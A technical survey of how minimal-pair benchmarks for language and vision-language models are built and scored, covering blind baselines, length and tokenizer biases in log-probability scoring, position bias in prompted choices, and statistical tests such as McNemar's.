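In very large sets, people check only a sample of the pairs. For BLiMP, 20 people judged five pairs from each pattern, or 335 of the 67,000 pairs. Warstadt and colleagues rejected a pattern if the majority disagreed with the label on more than one of its five pairs, which removed two further patterns. Sampling makes sense there because all the pairs from one pattern have the same construction. It is less reliable for foils that a language model writes one by one. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, had three people check 1% of their automatically made image captions. The judges chose the right caption about 94% of the time, so the other 99% probably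 contains some faulty pairs.

Another, more damaging flaw is that someone could choose the right caption without the photograph. Human judges can't catch this flaw, because they see the photograph when they choose.

### Passing without the ability

If the correct members are systematically shorter, more fluent or from another source than the foils, a model can pass the test by recognising that difference. Hsieh and colleagues found this problem in the older image-caption tests, whose builders had made foils by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. A reader can reject a foil like "The grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image. Hsieh and colleagues measured the effect with two blind baselines, which are systems without access to the input that matters, here the image. One was Vera, a program that rates how plausible a statement is, and the other was a grammar checker. They compared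 both with 17 versions of CLIP, a type of model that turns an image and a caption into vectors and scores how similar the vectors are. On nine of the ten test tasks, a blind baseline did better than the best CLIP model.

The flaw had also made a training method look more useful than it was. Training CLIP with word-swapped foils raised its accuracy on word-swapped test items from 69% to 94%. On the swapped foils that ChatGPT wrote for SugarCrepe, the same training raised its accuracy only from 71% to 76%. Most of the original gain therefore came from learning to recognize clumsy foils.

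Besides relying on ChatGPT's fluency, Hsieh and colleagues balanced the pairs by score. For every candidate pair, they subtracted Vera's score for the foil from its score for the correct caption, and did the same with the grammar checker's scores. They placed the pairs on a grid according to these two differences. They then compared each cell with the opposite cell, where both differences have the reverse sign, and randomly deleted pairs from the fuller one until both held the same number. In the remaining 7,512 pairs, the foil scores higher as often as the correct caption does, and both blind baselines score about 50%.

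### The 2025 audit of 17 benchmarks

Two years later, *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 test sets that check whether models match images and captions correctly. Ten ask for the right caption for an image, two for the right image for a caption, and five for both. It found four kinds of giveaway. Foils can be implausible, or differ in length from the correct captions. The correct captions may come from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs that many models have seen in training. When an image generator made the wrong images, a model can tell them from the real photographs.

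The main blind baseline was LLaMA 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, which received the two captions and no image. Udandarao and colleagues scored each caption by its log-probability, both summed over its tokens and averaged per token.

Every extra token makes the summed log-probability more negative, so the sum favours the shorter caption. The average removes most of that effect and mainly reflects which caption reads more naturally. The two scores can favour different captions. One correct caption in SugarCrepe is "A red fire hydrant on a city sidewalk", and its foil adds "and a trash can". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct caption has 8 tokens averaging −3.0 and the foil has 12 averaging −2.5. The sums are −24 and −30, so the correct caption has the higher sum, although the foil has the higher average.

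To see how lopsided each benchmark was, Udandarao and colleagues also averaged the difference between the two sums over its N pairs:

difference = (1/N) × Σ [ log P(correct) − log P(foil) ]

If the foils differed from the correct captions only in the error, the result would be near zero. Of the twelve sets tested this way, ARO, CREPE, VL-Checklist, VALSE, SugarCrepe and ColorFoil were furthest from zero.

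Their other blind baseline, BlindCap, is a model trained to write image captions. One version learned from images with their captions and another from the captions alone, each from 1.28 billion examples. Udandarao and colleagues then trained copies of both further on COCO to measure how much familiarity with COCO's style helps. In the test, BlindCap received only the two captions, and the one with the higher average score counted as its choice. The table compares the blind baselines with the CLIP model ViT-B/32, which also received the images. VL-Checklist is an older set that covers objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Chance is 50% throughout.

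| System | SugarCrepe | VALSE | VL-Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with the image | 72.9% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA 2, average | 52.5% | 65.4% | 58.3% |
| LLaMA 2, sum | 70.9% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| BlindCap, from captions | 78.8% | 60.3% | 79.1% |
| BlindCap, from images and captions | 79.0% | 60.7% | 79.2% |
| BlindCap, from captions, then COCO | 82.3% | 62.8% | 78.2% |
| BlindCap, from images and captions, then COCO | 82.4% | 62.5% | 78.3% |

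On each set, at least one system that was not given the image beat CLIP, by 9.5 points on SugarCrepe, 7.6 on VL-Checklist and 1.4 on VALSE. The length effect shows clearly in the SugarCrepe foils that mention an additional object, where LLaMA 2 scored 92% with the sum and 16% with the average. The 16% is as much evidence of the effect as the 92%, because a system that reversed those choices would score 84%.

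CLIP does use the image. When the foil replaced one object with another, it scored 91% on SugarCrepe, and the best blind system scored 72%. It also led on VL-Checklist's object pairs, 83% to 74%. But on VL-Checklist's relations between objects, BlindCap scored 88% and CLIP 64%, so a CLIP-like model that improved there might only have become better at judging captions without the image. A score on these tests therefore has to be compared with the best blind baseline as well as with chance. Parcalabescu and colleagues reported such baselines when they introduced VALSE. Two early GPT models that saw no images scored 75% and 77% on its spatial prepositions, and they warned that foils for prepositions and actions were likely to be less plausible than the captions.

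SugarCrepe's filtering should have prevented the result, and Udandarao and colleagues tested why it hadn't. The grammar checker used as one of the two filters scored 52.7%, averaged over the seven kinds of foil, which is close to chance, as Hsieh and colleagues intended. But two other models from the same family scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and a general language model, Flan-T5-XL, scored 79.5%. Filtering balances the pairs only on what the filter measures. A foil with an added object is longer than the correct caption however the grammar checker rates it, so any system that responds to length can still pick it out. Adding filters reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Gandhi and colleagues balanced their pairs against three text-only models, which now score between 48% and 50%, but a fourth model might detect a difference that those three don't measure.

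Similar giveaways affect tests that do not use pairs. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines tests of whether a model notices that a question has no answer. In one, a simple classifier perfectly separated answerable from unanswerable questions by their wording. In another, a classifier did so from the images alone, because the builders' masking had left visible traces. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy on AI2D, a widely used set of questions about diagrams, from the text alone.

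### Remedies and their limits

Udandarao and colleagues recommend that both members of a pair come from the same source, either people or a program. Sbrolli and colleagues do this for captions. Their program writes a caption such as "a red cube and a blue sphere" and makes the foil by swapping the colours, which leaves the words and the length unchanged. In translation, Vamvas and Sennrich have proposed machine-written references for a related reason. Swapping words does not always keep the two captions equally plausible. One part of VALSE swaps the participants in an action, which can produce foils like "A ball throws a tennis player". LLaMA 2 identified the correct caption in 89% of these pairs without the image, 20 points more than CLIP with it. Colours are safer to swap because many objects come in any colour.

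Another remedy is to use several foils for each correct caption. With three objects and three colours, Sbrolli and colleagues can make five foils by reordering the colours, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly from one in two to one in six. Allowing repeated objects and colours gives 728 foils. More foils do not help if they all share the same flaw. If every foil is longer than the correct caption, a system that always picks the shortest text will still pass.

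A two-by-two item removes the text-only shortcut. It has two images and two captions, and each caption is right for exactly one image. A system that ignores the images gives a caption the same score whichever image comes with it, so it picks the same caption both times and is right once. If the test requires both choices to be correct, that system scores zero. The item needs a second image, which has to match the first in everything but the tested difference. *BiVLC* (2024), a set of almost 3,000 such items, uses a real photograph for the original caption and a generated image for the foil. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that models tended to match both captions with the generated image. Their accuracy was more than 68 points higher when that was the right choice than when the photograph was. *BiVLC* had closed the shortcut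 through the text, but the difference in origin moved into the images. Two-by-two items are impossible where there is no input to swap, as when a language model compares "The cats sleep" with "The cats sleeps".

Counterbalancing means arranging the items so that each possible answer is right equally often. Without it, a system can score high by always giving the same kind of answer, such as the singular verb on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues. LingEval97's negation pairs are unbalanced when pooled, since the foil adds a negation in 22,760 of them and removes one in only 4,043. A system that always chose the translation without the negation would pass 85% of them. Sennrich reported the two groups separately, which makes such a bias visible. One of his systems scored 98.5% on added negations and 88.4% on removed ones. VALSE is balanced by design, with half of its correct captions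 about the presence of things stating that there are none, and its yes/no answers split evenly.

The order of the options needs the same treatment when the tester puts both into a prompt and asks the model to choose. Delisle and Perona gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a caption and two images. It chose correctly 76.5% of the time when the right image came first and 30.0% when it came second. So they asked every question twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Averaging cancels the bias toward the first image in the total, but it cannot show what the model would have answered without that bias. Human judges may have a similar bias, so Beauchemin and colleagues randomised the order in which their speakers read the two sentences.

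Even if every blind baseline fails a test, other models may pass it without fully using the input. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) studied POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without the picture, all seven models tested fell to nearly 50%. But when Lan and colleagues deleted a random 75% of the tokens that represent the image, two of the models lost only about 3%, and two others showed no steady decline. The remaining tokens may have carried some information from the deleted ones, so Lan and colleagues also edited the pictures, replacing the object in question with an unrelated one. Six models still said the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases, apparently because of the rest of the scene.

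## How a pair is scored

Testers score a sentence in several ways, and two of these methods can rank the same pair in opposite orders, especially when the correct sentence and the foil have different numbers of tokens.

### Sum or average

For a sentence x with n tokens, the basic score is the log-probability:

sum(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Most grammar tests use this sum. According to *TokEval* (2026), the widely used program lm-evaluation-harness applies it to BLiMP and to MultiBLiMP, a similar set covering 101 languages, even when the two members of a pair have different numbers of tokens.

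As with the image captions, the sum favours the shorter member. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the average:

mean(x) = sum(x) / n

Translation tests usually score each output by the mean of its token log-probabilities rather than the sum. Vamvas and Sennrich, for example, make some of their foils by deleting a clause, and the sum would give these foils a large advantage because they have fewer tokens.

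Suppose a correct sentence has 6 tokens with a total natural log-probability of −18, and its foil has 8 tokens with a total of −20. The correct sentence has the higher sum, which makes it about seven times as probable under the model, but the foil has the higher mean, at −2.5 per token against −3.0.

There are compromises between the two. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) tests a softer penalty that divides the sum by ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8, which grows more slowly than n. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes dividing by the text's length in bytes, which corrects for length without depending on how the model splits words into tokens. The table shows all four scores for the invented pair, assuming that the correct sentence takes up 30 bytes and the foil 32.

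| Score | Correct sentence | Foil | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −18 | −20 | Correct |
| Mean per token | −3.00 | −2.50 | Foil |
| Softer length penalty | −11.08 | −10.77 | Foil |
| Mean per byte | −0.600 | −0.625 | Correct |

The foil has the higher mean because its two extra tokens subtract only 2 points in total, compared with an average of 3 per token in the correct sentence. Any predictable token raises the mean in this way. The second half of a split word is often predictable, because few endings fit the first half.

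### Words that the tokenizer splits

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps common words whole and splits others. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that a model reliably gives the same string a lower log-probability when the tokenizer splits it in two instead of keeping it whole. The summed log-probability therefore favours the member of the pair with fewer splits.

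In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English. Their tokenizer split "himself" into two tokens but kept the other reflexive pronouns, such as "herself", as one. On 1,000 pairs like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", their largest model scored 75.0% with the sum and 62.1% with the mean. They conclude that the split makes the sum count too many of these pairs as correct, since when "himself" is the foil, the correct sentence scores higher partly because it has fewer tokens.

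The mean has its own bias, which shows in their pairs with words like "anymore". The correct sentence, "I'm not playing anymore", is longer than the foil, "I'm playing anymore". Their smallest model scored 34.0% with the sum and 81.0% with the mean. The researchers also trained models after filtering out the training sentences that contained this pattern. The smallest of these scored 18.0% with the sum and 75.0% with the mean, and the largest scored 54.0% and 91.0%. These models saw few or no examples of the pattern, so much of their success with the mean probably comes from the extra word rather than from having learned the rule. In two other kinds of pair, the sum and the mean gave the same accuracy for every model.

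*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found a similar overcorrection with verbs whose singular form takes two tokens and whose plural form takes one. After the early stages of training, the singular always had the higher mean. A tester using the mean would conclude that the model strongly preferred the singular, but much of that apparent preference came from the scoring.

Scoring by the mean can also reveal an ability that the sum hides. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 19 models on 1,444 Ukrainian pairs. Standard Ukrainian changes the ending of a name when the speaker addresses its owner, so a person calling Oleh says "Olezhe". These forms are on average 0.46 tokens longer than the ordinary ones. They scored higher than the ordinary forms in 15.3% of pairs by the sum and 32.3% by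 the mean. Lapa, a 12-billion-parameter model trained further on Ukrainian, rose from 56% to 95%. On the other five kinds of error in the set, the mean lowered the average score, for example from 77.3% to 64.9% on expressions borrowed from Russian.

Over a mixed set of sentences, these effects may largely cancel out. *Testing the limits of natural language models* used sentence probabilities to predict which of two sentences people would prefer. Taking length into account improved the predictions by only 0.95% on average and did not change the ranking of the models. Length matters when it correlates with the right answer, as it does for "not … anymore" and the Ukrainian names. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing pairs with equal token counts, but each model family has its own tokenizer, so a pair balanced for one may be unbalanced for another. Babarytskyi and colleagues publish both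 scores and treat a disagreement between them as a finding.

### Scoring only the part that matters

Warstadt and colleagues describe two ways of comparing the members only at the point where they diverge. In the one-prefix version, both members begin with the same words c, and the tester compares the probabilities of the two possible next words, v and w:

log P(v | c) compared with log P(w | c)

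This suits "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". In the two-prefix version, the beginnings differ and the next word is the same:

log P(w | c₁) compared with log P(w | c₂)

This version suits a pair such as "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". The tester checks whether "ever" is more probable after "No students have" than after "Most students have". Since the model scores the same word both times, the word's length and frequency cannot determine the result. Both versions of the test require the error to show at a single place in the sentence, and in many pairs it doesn't. Sindlinger and colleagues add that the result still depends on how the tokenizer splits the parts that differ.

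Leaving out a shared beginning does not affect a comparison of sums, but it can change a comparison of means. Suppose the first five tokens of the invented pair are the same in both sentences and total −17.5. The correct sentence then ends with one token at −0.5, and the foil with three tokens totalling −2.5. The correct sentence has the higher mean over these endings, −0.5 against −0.83, but the foil has the higher mean over the whole sentences because its low-scoring shared beginning is averaged with more tokens.

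### Subtracting what the model expects anyway

Some outputs are probable whatever the context, and a tester can subtract that part. Popa and colleagues score Romanian sentences with SLOR:

SLOR(x) = [ log P(x) − log P₁(x) ] / n

P₁(x) is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies, ignoring their order. SLOR thus corrects for rare words as well as for length.

None of these corrections makes single-sentence scores reliable enough to replace pairs. Hu and colleagues compared several on English sentences, and the mean and SLOR did best. But a randomly chosen grammatical sentence still outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, while the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of matched pairs.

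If the test has an input x, such as a question or an image, the tester can divide the probability of an output a by its probability without the input. In logarithms, this is a subtraction:

gain(a) = log P(a | x) − log P(a)

The gain measures how much the input raises the output's probability. Suppose a model that sees a photograph gives the right caption a log-probability of −20 and the foil −18, so the foil scores higher. Without the photograph, the captions get −30 and −22. The photograph raises the right caption by 10 and the foil by only 4, so the right caption has the larger gain. Scoring by gain removes the advantage of a caption that is likelier even without the photograph, which is also what lets blind baselines pass badly built tests. To compute the gain, the tester must replace the missing input with something. *Lessons from the Trenches* lists an empty text, the marker that opens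 a text, and a placeholder such as "Answer:", which may give different results.

Subtraction does not help when an answer has several spellings. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, points out that a model may split the probability of one answer among "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", so that a wrong answer with only one spelling scores better. He gives all the options the same format and repeats the test with other formats. He scores options by surprisal, the negative log-probability, so the preferred option has the lowest score.

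### Models that fill in blanks

Masked language models, such as BERT, learn to restore hidden words using the text on both sides. They do not read from left to right, so the chain rule does not give them a probability for a whole sentence. Testers instead use the pseudo-log-likelihood. The program hides one token, reads off the probability that the model gives the true token in that place, restores it and moves on to the next:

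PLL(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | all the other tokens of x)

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses the pair "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". If the first has an average log-probability of −0.8 per token and the second −6.0, the model passes because it scores the grammatical sentence higher. Scoring a sentence requires running the model once per token.

A masked model's score is not the probability of the sentence, because each term already depends on the words that follow. The score therefore cannot be compared with the log-probability from a model like GPT-2, though the two models' contrastive accuracies can be compared. Words that are split into pieces cause another problem. If the program hides only "him" in "himself", the missing piece is easy to guess from "self". Popa and colleagues avoid this with a version of the score that works on whole words.

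### When the probabilities are hidden

Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, without the probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, note that OpenAI stopped giving out arbitrary token log-probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Diffusion models for images and video don't give a simple probability either, so testers use the model's error at removing noise instead.

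For language models, the usual substitute is to put both members into a prompt and ask which is better. Oba and Sugawara (2026) had to combine methods in *CxMP*, which tests whether a model understands, for example, that "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder. They used the mean log-probability for models that read from left to right, the pseudo-log-likelihood for masked models, and prompts for GPT-5. GPT-5 interpreted most constructions correctly, while open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. Because GPT-5 was tested differently, part of its lead could come from the method.

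A prompted choice is also vulnerable to position bias, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the first of two images. Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, had 12 models choose between two French translations, shown in both orders, and measured the bias as

inconsistency = | A₁ − A₂ | / (A₁ + A₂)

where A₁ is the accuracy when the correct translation comes first and A₂ the accuracy when it comes second. A model that always answers "1" gets the maximum of 1, and Gemini's results on the image pairs would give 0.44. On pairs that differ in a pronoun, GPT-4o scored 97% with an inconsistency of 0.01 when the prompt told it to reason step by step. With three simpler prompts, it scored between 88% and 92%, with inconsistencies of 0.06 to 0.12. Reasoning did not help every model. GPT-4 got 88% with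 it and at least 90% without.

Random guessing gives 50% in both orders and so an inconsistency of zero, which means that a zero does not show that a model answers reliably. Babarytskyi and colleagues check each pair separately and measure order consistency, the share of pairs for which the model picks the same sentence in both orders. Guessing gives about 50%, and always choosing the same letter gives zero. Across their 19 models the average was 24%, and ten models were below 5%. Training to follow instructions mattered more than size. All four models above 60% had this training, and no model without it reached 20%, including two with 12 billion parameters.

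Babarytskyi and colleagues could see the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", so they calculated a margin for each question q:

m(q) = log P(letter of the correct sentence | q) − log P(letter of the foil | q)

The margins from the two orders were averaged, and the answer counted as correct if the average was above zero. The 12-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 scored 84.6% this way, although it answered only 19% of the pairs consistently across the two orders. It was right on all of those pairs.

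They interpret the 84.6% as a product of position bias rather than competence, but this does not follow from their formula. If the sentences themselves contribute d to the margin, and a preference for the first position adds b when the correct sentence comes first and subtracts b when it comes second, the two margins are d + b and d − b. Their average is d, so a fixed position bias cancels, and a model with only that bias would score about 50%. The warning does apply if the tester sees only the chosen letters. The model would then be right on the 19% of pairs it answers consistently and on half of the rest, for a score of about 60%. The same model can therefore score 60% or 85% on the same prompts, depending on whether the tester can see its probabilities.

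### Does asking understate what a model can do?

Hu and Levy tested this on six models from before the chatbot era: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The direct method compares the probabilities a model assigns to words, such as "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompted method puts the same words in a question, such as "What word is most likely to come next?" If a model's answers perfectly reflected its predictions, the two methods would give the same probabilities.

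Hu and Levy compared two ways of scoring a pair, which were measuring the probabilities a model assigns directly and asking the model in a prompt. They used 395 pairs with a plausible and an implausible last word, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", and 735 grammar pairs from BLiMP and a similar set. They tried three wordings of each prompt and averaged over both orders of the options. The direct method nearly always gave the highest accuracy. Among the prompts, asking for a choice between two sentences worked better than asking whether a single sentence was good English, for every model that did better than chance. The less a prompt resembled plain next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones.

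Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a prompt is not good evidence that it lacks the ability, because a prompt also tests whether the model can report on its own predictions. This countered several claims of the time, based on prompts alone, that language models do not grasp grammar. They acknowledged that they had given the models no worked examples and had not tested any chat models.

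Later evidence is mixed. Babarytskyi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the four models whose order consistency was above 60%. For three of them, the two methods did not differ significantly. For the fourth, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, 10.4% of the pairs were scored correctly only by probability and 6.9% only by prompting. This small gap is in the same direction as the one Hu and Levy found. One version of Lapa did better with prompting (98.6%) than with probability (88.6%), but it was left out of the comparison because its order consistency was 57%.

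*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probabilities gave lower accuracy than prompts for nearly all its models, the opposite of Hu and Levy's result. It tested scalar inference, the step from "some" to "not all". For example, a listener who hears that some students passed usually concludes that some failed. Perhaps a question draws more attention to an implied meaning than a comparison of probabilities does. The two methods measure different abilities, and neither gives a lower bound on the other. For models that mostly choose answers by their position, though, only the probabilities are informative.

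### Two-by-two items

A two-by-two item yields four scores, one for every combination of image and caption. Write s(c, i) for the score of caption c with image i, and let c₁ belong to i₁ and c₂ to i₂. Delisle and Perona give the three usual measures. An item passes from image to text if each image scores higher with its own caption:

s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₂, i₁) and s(c₂, i₂) > s(c₁, i₂)

It passes from text to image if each caption scores higher with its own image:

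s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₁, i₂) and s(c₂, i₂) > s(c₂, i₁)

The group score counts the items that pass in both directions. The invented scores below pass in only one.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Caption 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image, so the item passes in the text-to-image direction. But image 2 scores higher with caption 1 than with its own caption, so the item fails in the image-to-text direction. The model gives caption 1 high scores with both images.

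If the four scores are random, each direction passes with probability 1/4, because it consists of two comparisons that share no scores, and each comes out right half the time. The chance level of the group score, which requires both directions to pass, is 1/6. An item passes both ways exactly when the two matching scores are higher than the two mismatched ones, and this happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four scores. The chance level is higher than 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 because the two directions use the same four scores and so are not independent. A model that passes one direction by luck has a 2/3 chance of passing the other.

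A model can score below these levels just by favouring one caption whatever the image, as in the table, so a result this low does not mean that the model has the two images reversed.

With a model that generates captions, s(c, i) can be the log-probability of the caption given the image. In the text-to-image direction, the tester scores the same caption with two images, so the caption's length does not affect the comparison, and neither does subtracting its log-probability without an image. In the image-to-text direction, the tester scores two different captions with the same image, so the problems of length and likelihood return. Tests of tone of voice in speech translation also use two-by-two items, with recordings in place of images.

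### How much the score could vary by chance

A test set is a sample of all the pairs that the tester could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy p on N independent pairs, the 95% interval reaches about

1.96 × √( p (1 − p) / N )

to either side. At 80% accuracy this is 7.8 percentage points on 100 pairs and 3.9 on 400. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many pairs.

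The normal-approximation formula for a 95% confidence interval works badly near 0% and 100%. For 97 correct answers out of 100, it gives an interval from 93.7% to 100.3%, although a score cannot exceed 100%. Babarytskyi and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and here runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. GPT-4o's score of 97% on pronouns comes from 100 items. Ataee and colleagues showed each item twice, but this adds little certainty because the two answers concern the same sentences and are not independent.

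Pairs built from the same template are not independent either. The 184 Ukrainian pairs with expressions borrowed from Russian use 46 expressions in four contexts each. If a model always got all four contexts right or all four wrong, the set would carry no more information than 46 independent pairs. At 80% accuracy, the interval would be ±11.6 points instead of ±5.8.

Technical faults can distort scores more than sampling error does. On Babarytskyi and colleagues' hardware, three 12-billion-parameter models initially returned "not a number" instead of a log-probability for every sentence. A program that only checked which score was higher would have recorded these models as wrong on all 1,444 pairs. The researchers also compressed some models to fit them into memory, and they warn against interpreting differences of a few points between models loaded in different ways.

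### Comparing two models

Two models usually take the same test, and comparing their separate intervals ignores this. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which exactly one of the models is right. If b is the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right, the statistic is

χ² = ( | b − c | − 1 )² / ( b + c )

Pairs that both models pass or both fail don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other, so b and c would be close. A value above 3.84 would then occur less than 5% of the time.

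For example, one model scores 80% and another 85% on the same 400 pairs. Their intervals overlap, since the first extends up to 83.9% and the second down to 81.5%. If only the second model is right on 25 pairs and only the first is right on 5, χ² is 19² / 30 = 12.0, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If those counts are 70 and 50, the accuracies are the same, but χ² is 19² / 120 = 3.0, which is not significant. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two percentages alone.

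Babarytskyi and colleagues used the test to compare Lapa with Gemma 3 12B, the model it was built from by further training on Ukrainian. Lapa got 164 pairs right that Gemma had got wrong, and 37 wrong that Gemma had got right, which gives a χ² of 79. They also used the test to compare two ways of scoring one model, with probabilities and with prompts. On their 60 pairs about the case that a verb requires, another Ukrainian model scored 10 points lower than the Gemma model it came from, which they attributed to chance.

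Resampling is an alternative that also works for averages over several training runs. Popa and colleagues randomly draw pairs within each error type, with replacement, so some pairs can appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the difference between two conditions on the same draw, matching training runs that started from the same random seed. Over many draws, the spread of these differences shows how much the result depends on which pairs are in the test.

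## Grammar and meaning in language models

Warstadt and colleagues sorted the 67 patterns of BLiMP, each with 1,000 English pairs, into twelve groups. The table shows one pair from each of six groups and the accuracy of three kinds of judge in 2019.

| Group | Correct sentence | Foil | 5-gram model | GPT-2 | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
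| Objects a verb allows | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 71.9% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Question words and gaps | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 60.2% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
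| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| All twelve groups | | | 61.2% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

GPT-2 matched people on agreement and did worst on islands, the limits on which words a question can move to the front. For example, English speakers can't move "which" to the front and leave "bikes" behind. Warstadt and colleagues extended the learning curves of two smaller networks and estimated that they would need more than 10²⁰ tokens to match people on islands and polarity items. That is several million times the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, a large model from 2024.

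The last column shows how often an individual judge picked the intended sentence. A majority of the 20 judges picked it in 96.4% of the pairs. Some labels are still doubtful. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* counts 19 judged BLiMP pairs in which no majority chose the intended sentence, perhaps because of dialect or because acceptability is a matter of degree. The three commercial language models in that study were bad at finding such pairs and flagged few of those that people reject. They also flagged pairs that people accept but ten smaller models tend to get wrong, so deleting the flagged pairs makes the test easier and leaves most of the doubtful labels in place.

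### Scores since GPT-2

Language models are much larger than they were in 2019, but their BLiMP scores have barely changed. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested seven models, released between 2023 and 2026 and trained only to predict text, on the original pairs. Mistral 7B, the oldest, scored highest at 81.9%, and a 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 scored lowest at 78.4%. By comparison, a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters scored 81.5%. Oba and Sugawara tracked the scores of two versions of OLMo 2, an open model, during training. Both reached about 80% after 50 billion tokens and gained only another point or two over the trillions that followed.

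Models do worse than chance on a few patterns, which lowers the average. Warstadt and colleagues noticed that their models failed on pairs like the one about Brett and the waiters. The seven newer models average 39.5% accuracy on that pattern and 33.9% on a version with longer sentences. The word "that" is probably much more common than "what" after "knew", and nothing looks wrong with the foil until it ends without saying what the waiters find. To score the correct sentence higher, a model would have to give the foil's full stop a probability low enough to outweigh the advantage of "that".

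Attractors also lower accuracy about as much as they did in 2019. GPT-2's accuracy on subject-verb agreement was 22 points lower when a noun of the other number came between the subject and the verb, as in "The sisters who met Cheryl bake". For the newer models, the median loss from such a clause is 22.3 points. It shrank to 4.0 points when White and Arase put "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence. The models evidently have the information needed for agreement but do not always use it when they score a sentence on its own.

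Using newly generated pairs with common words, White and Arase also asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable and compared the probability of "Yes" within each pair. Google's instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 31B scored 59.1% by sentence probability and 89.0% by "Yes" answers, the latter about the same as one person's accuracy on the original BLiMP. Two other instruction-trained models showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. White and Arase suggest that this training makes the probability of a bare sentence reflect the format of a conversation more than grammar. The smallest Gemma 4 model, which had no such training, scored only 56.4% by "Yes" answers. Each method therefore understates what some models can do, so the flat BLiMP scores are partly a product of the method.

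### Rare words

Most BLiMP sentences use common words, so a model might pass because it has seen similar phrases rather than learned a rule. To test this, White and Arase generated all 67 patterns again in three sets, choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives by frequency. Words in the common set occur at least three times per million words of English, while those in the rarest set occur between once in about 6 million and once in about 60 million words. One correct sentence from the rarest set is "Shysters thieve". Its foil, "Shysters chasten", is ungrammatical because "chasten" needs an object.

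Rare words made the sentences much less probable but seldom changed which member of a pair scored higher. The seven models lost 0.6 to 2.6 points of accuracy between the common and the rarest set, but these averages combine gains on some patterns with losses on others. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 65.8% on one pattern with passive sentences, where a model must know whether the particular verb takes an object. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is correct and "Splicers weren't flounced" is wrong, because "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" does not.

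Accuracy on agreement across an attractor rose from 66.3% to 74.7% as the words became rarer. White and Arase explain this with sentences like "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers". The foil has "have" instead of "has", and "sergeants have" is a natural sequence of words. In the rarest set the corresponding sequence is "zombis have", which rarely appears in training data and so misleads models less.

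People struggle with the rarest words too. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, most from patterns on which the models had declined. On those patterns, the speakers could not decide in 15.6% of cases with common words and 32.5% with the rarest. When they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest. The models' decline on these pairs, measured by "Yes" answers, was 6.7 points, but it shrank to 4.2 points when White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence.

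Familiar word combinations explain little of the average score on BLiMP. White and Arase looked up combinations of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English. The collection lacked 9.3% of the combinations in the original BLiMP and 86.3% of those in the rarest set, yet average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower on the rarest set.

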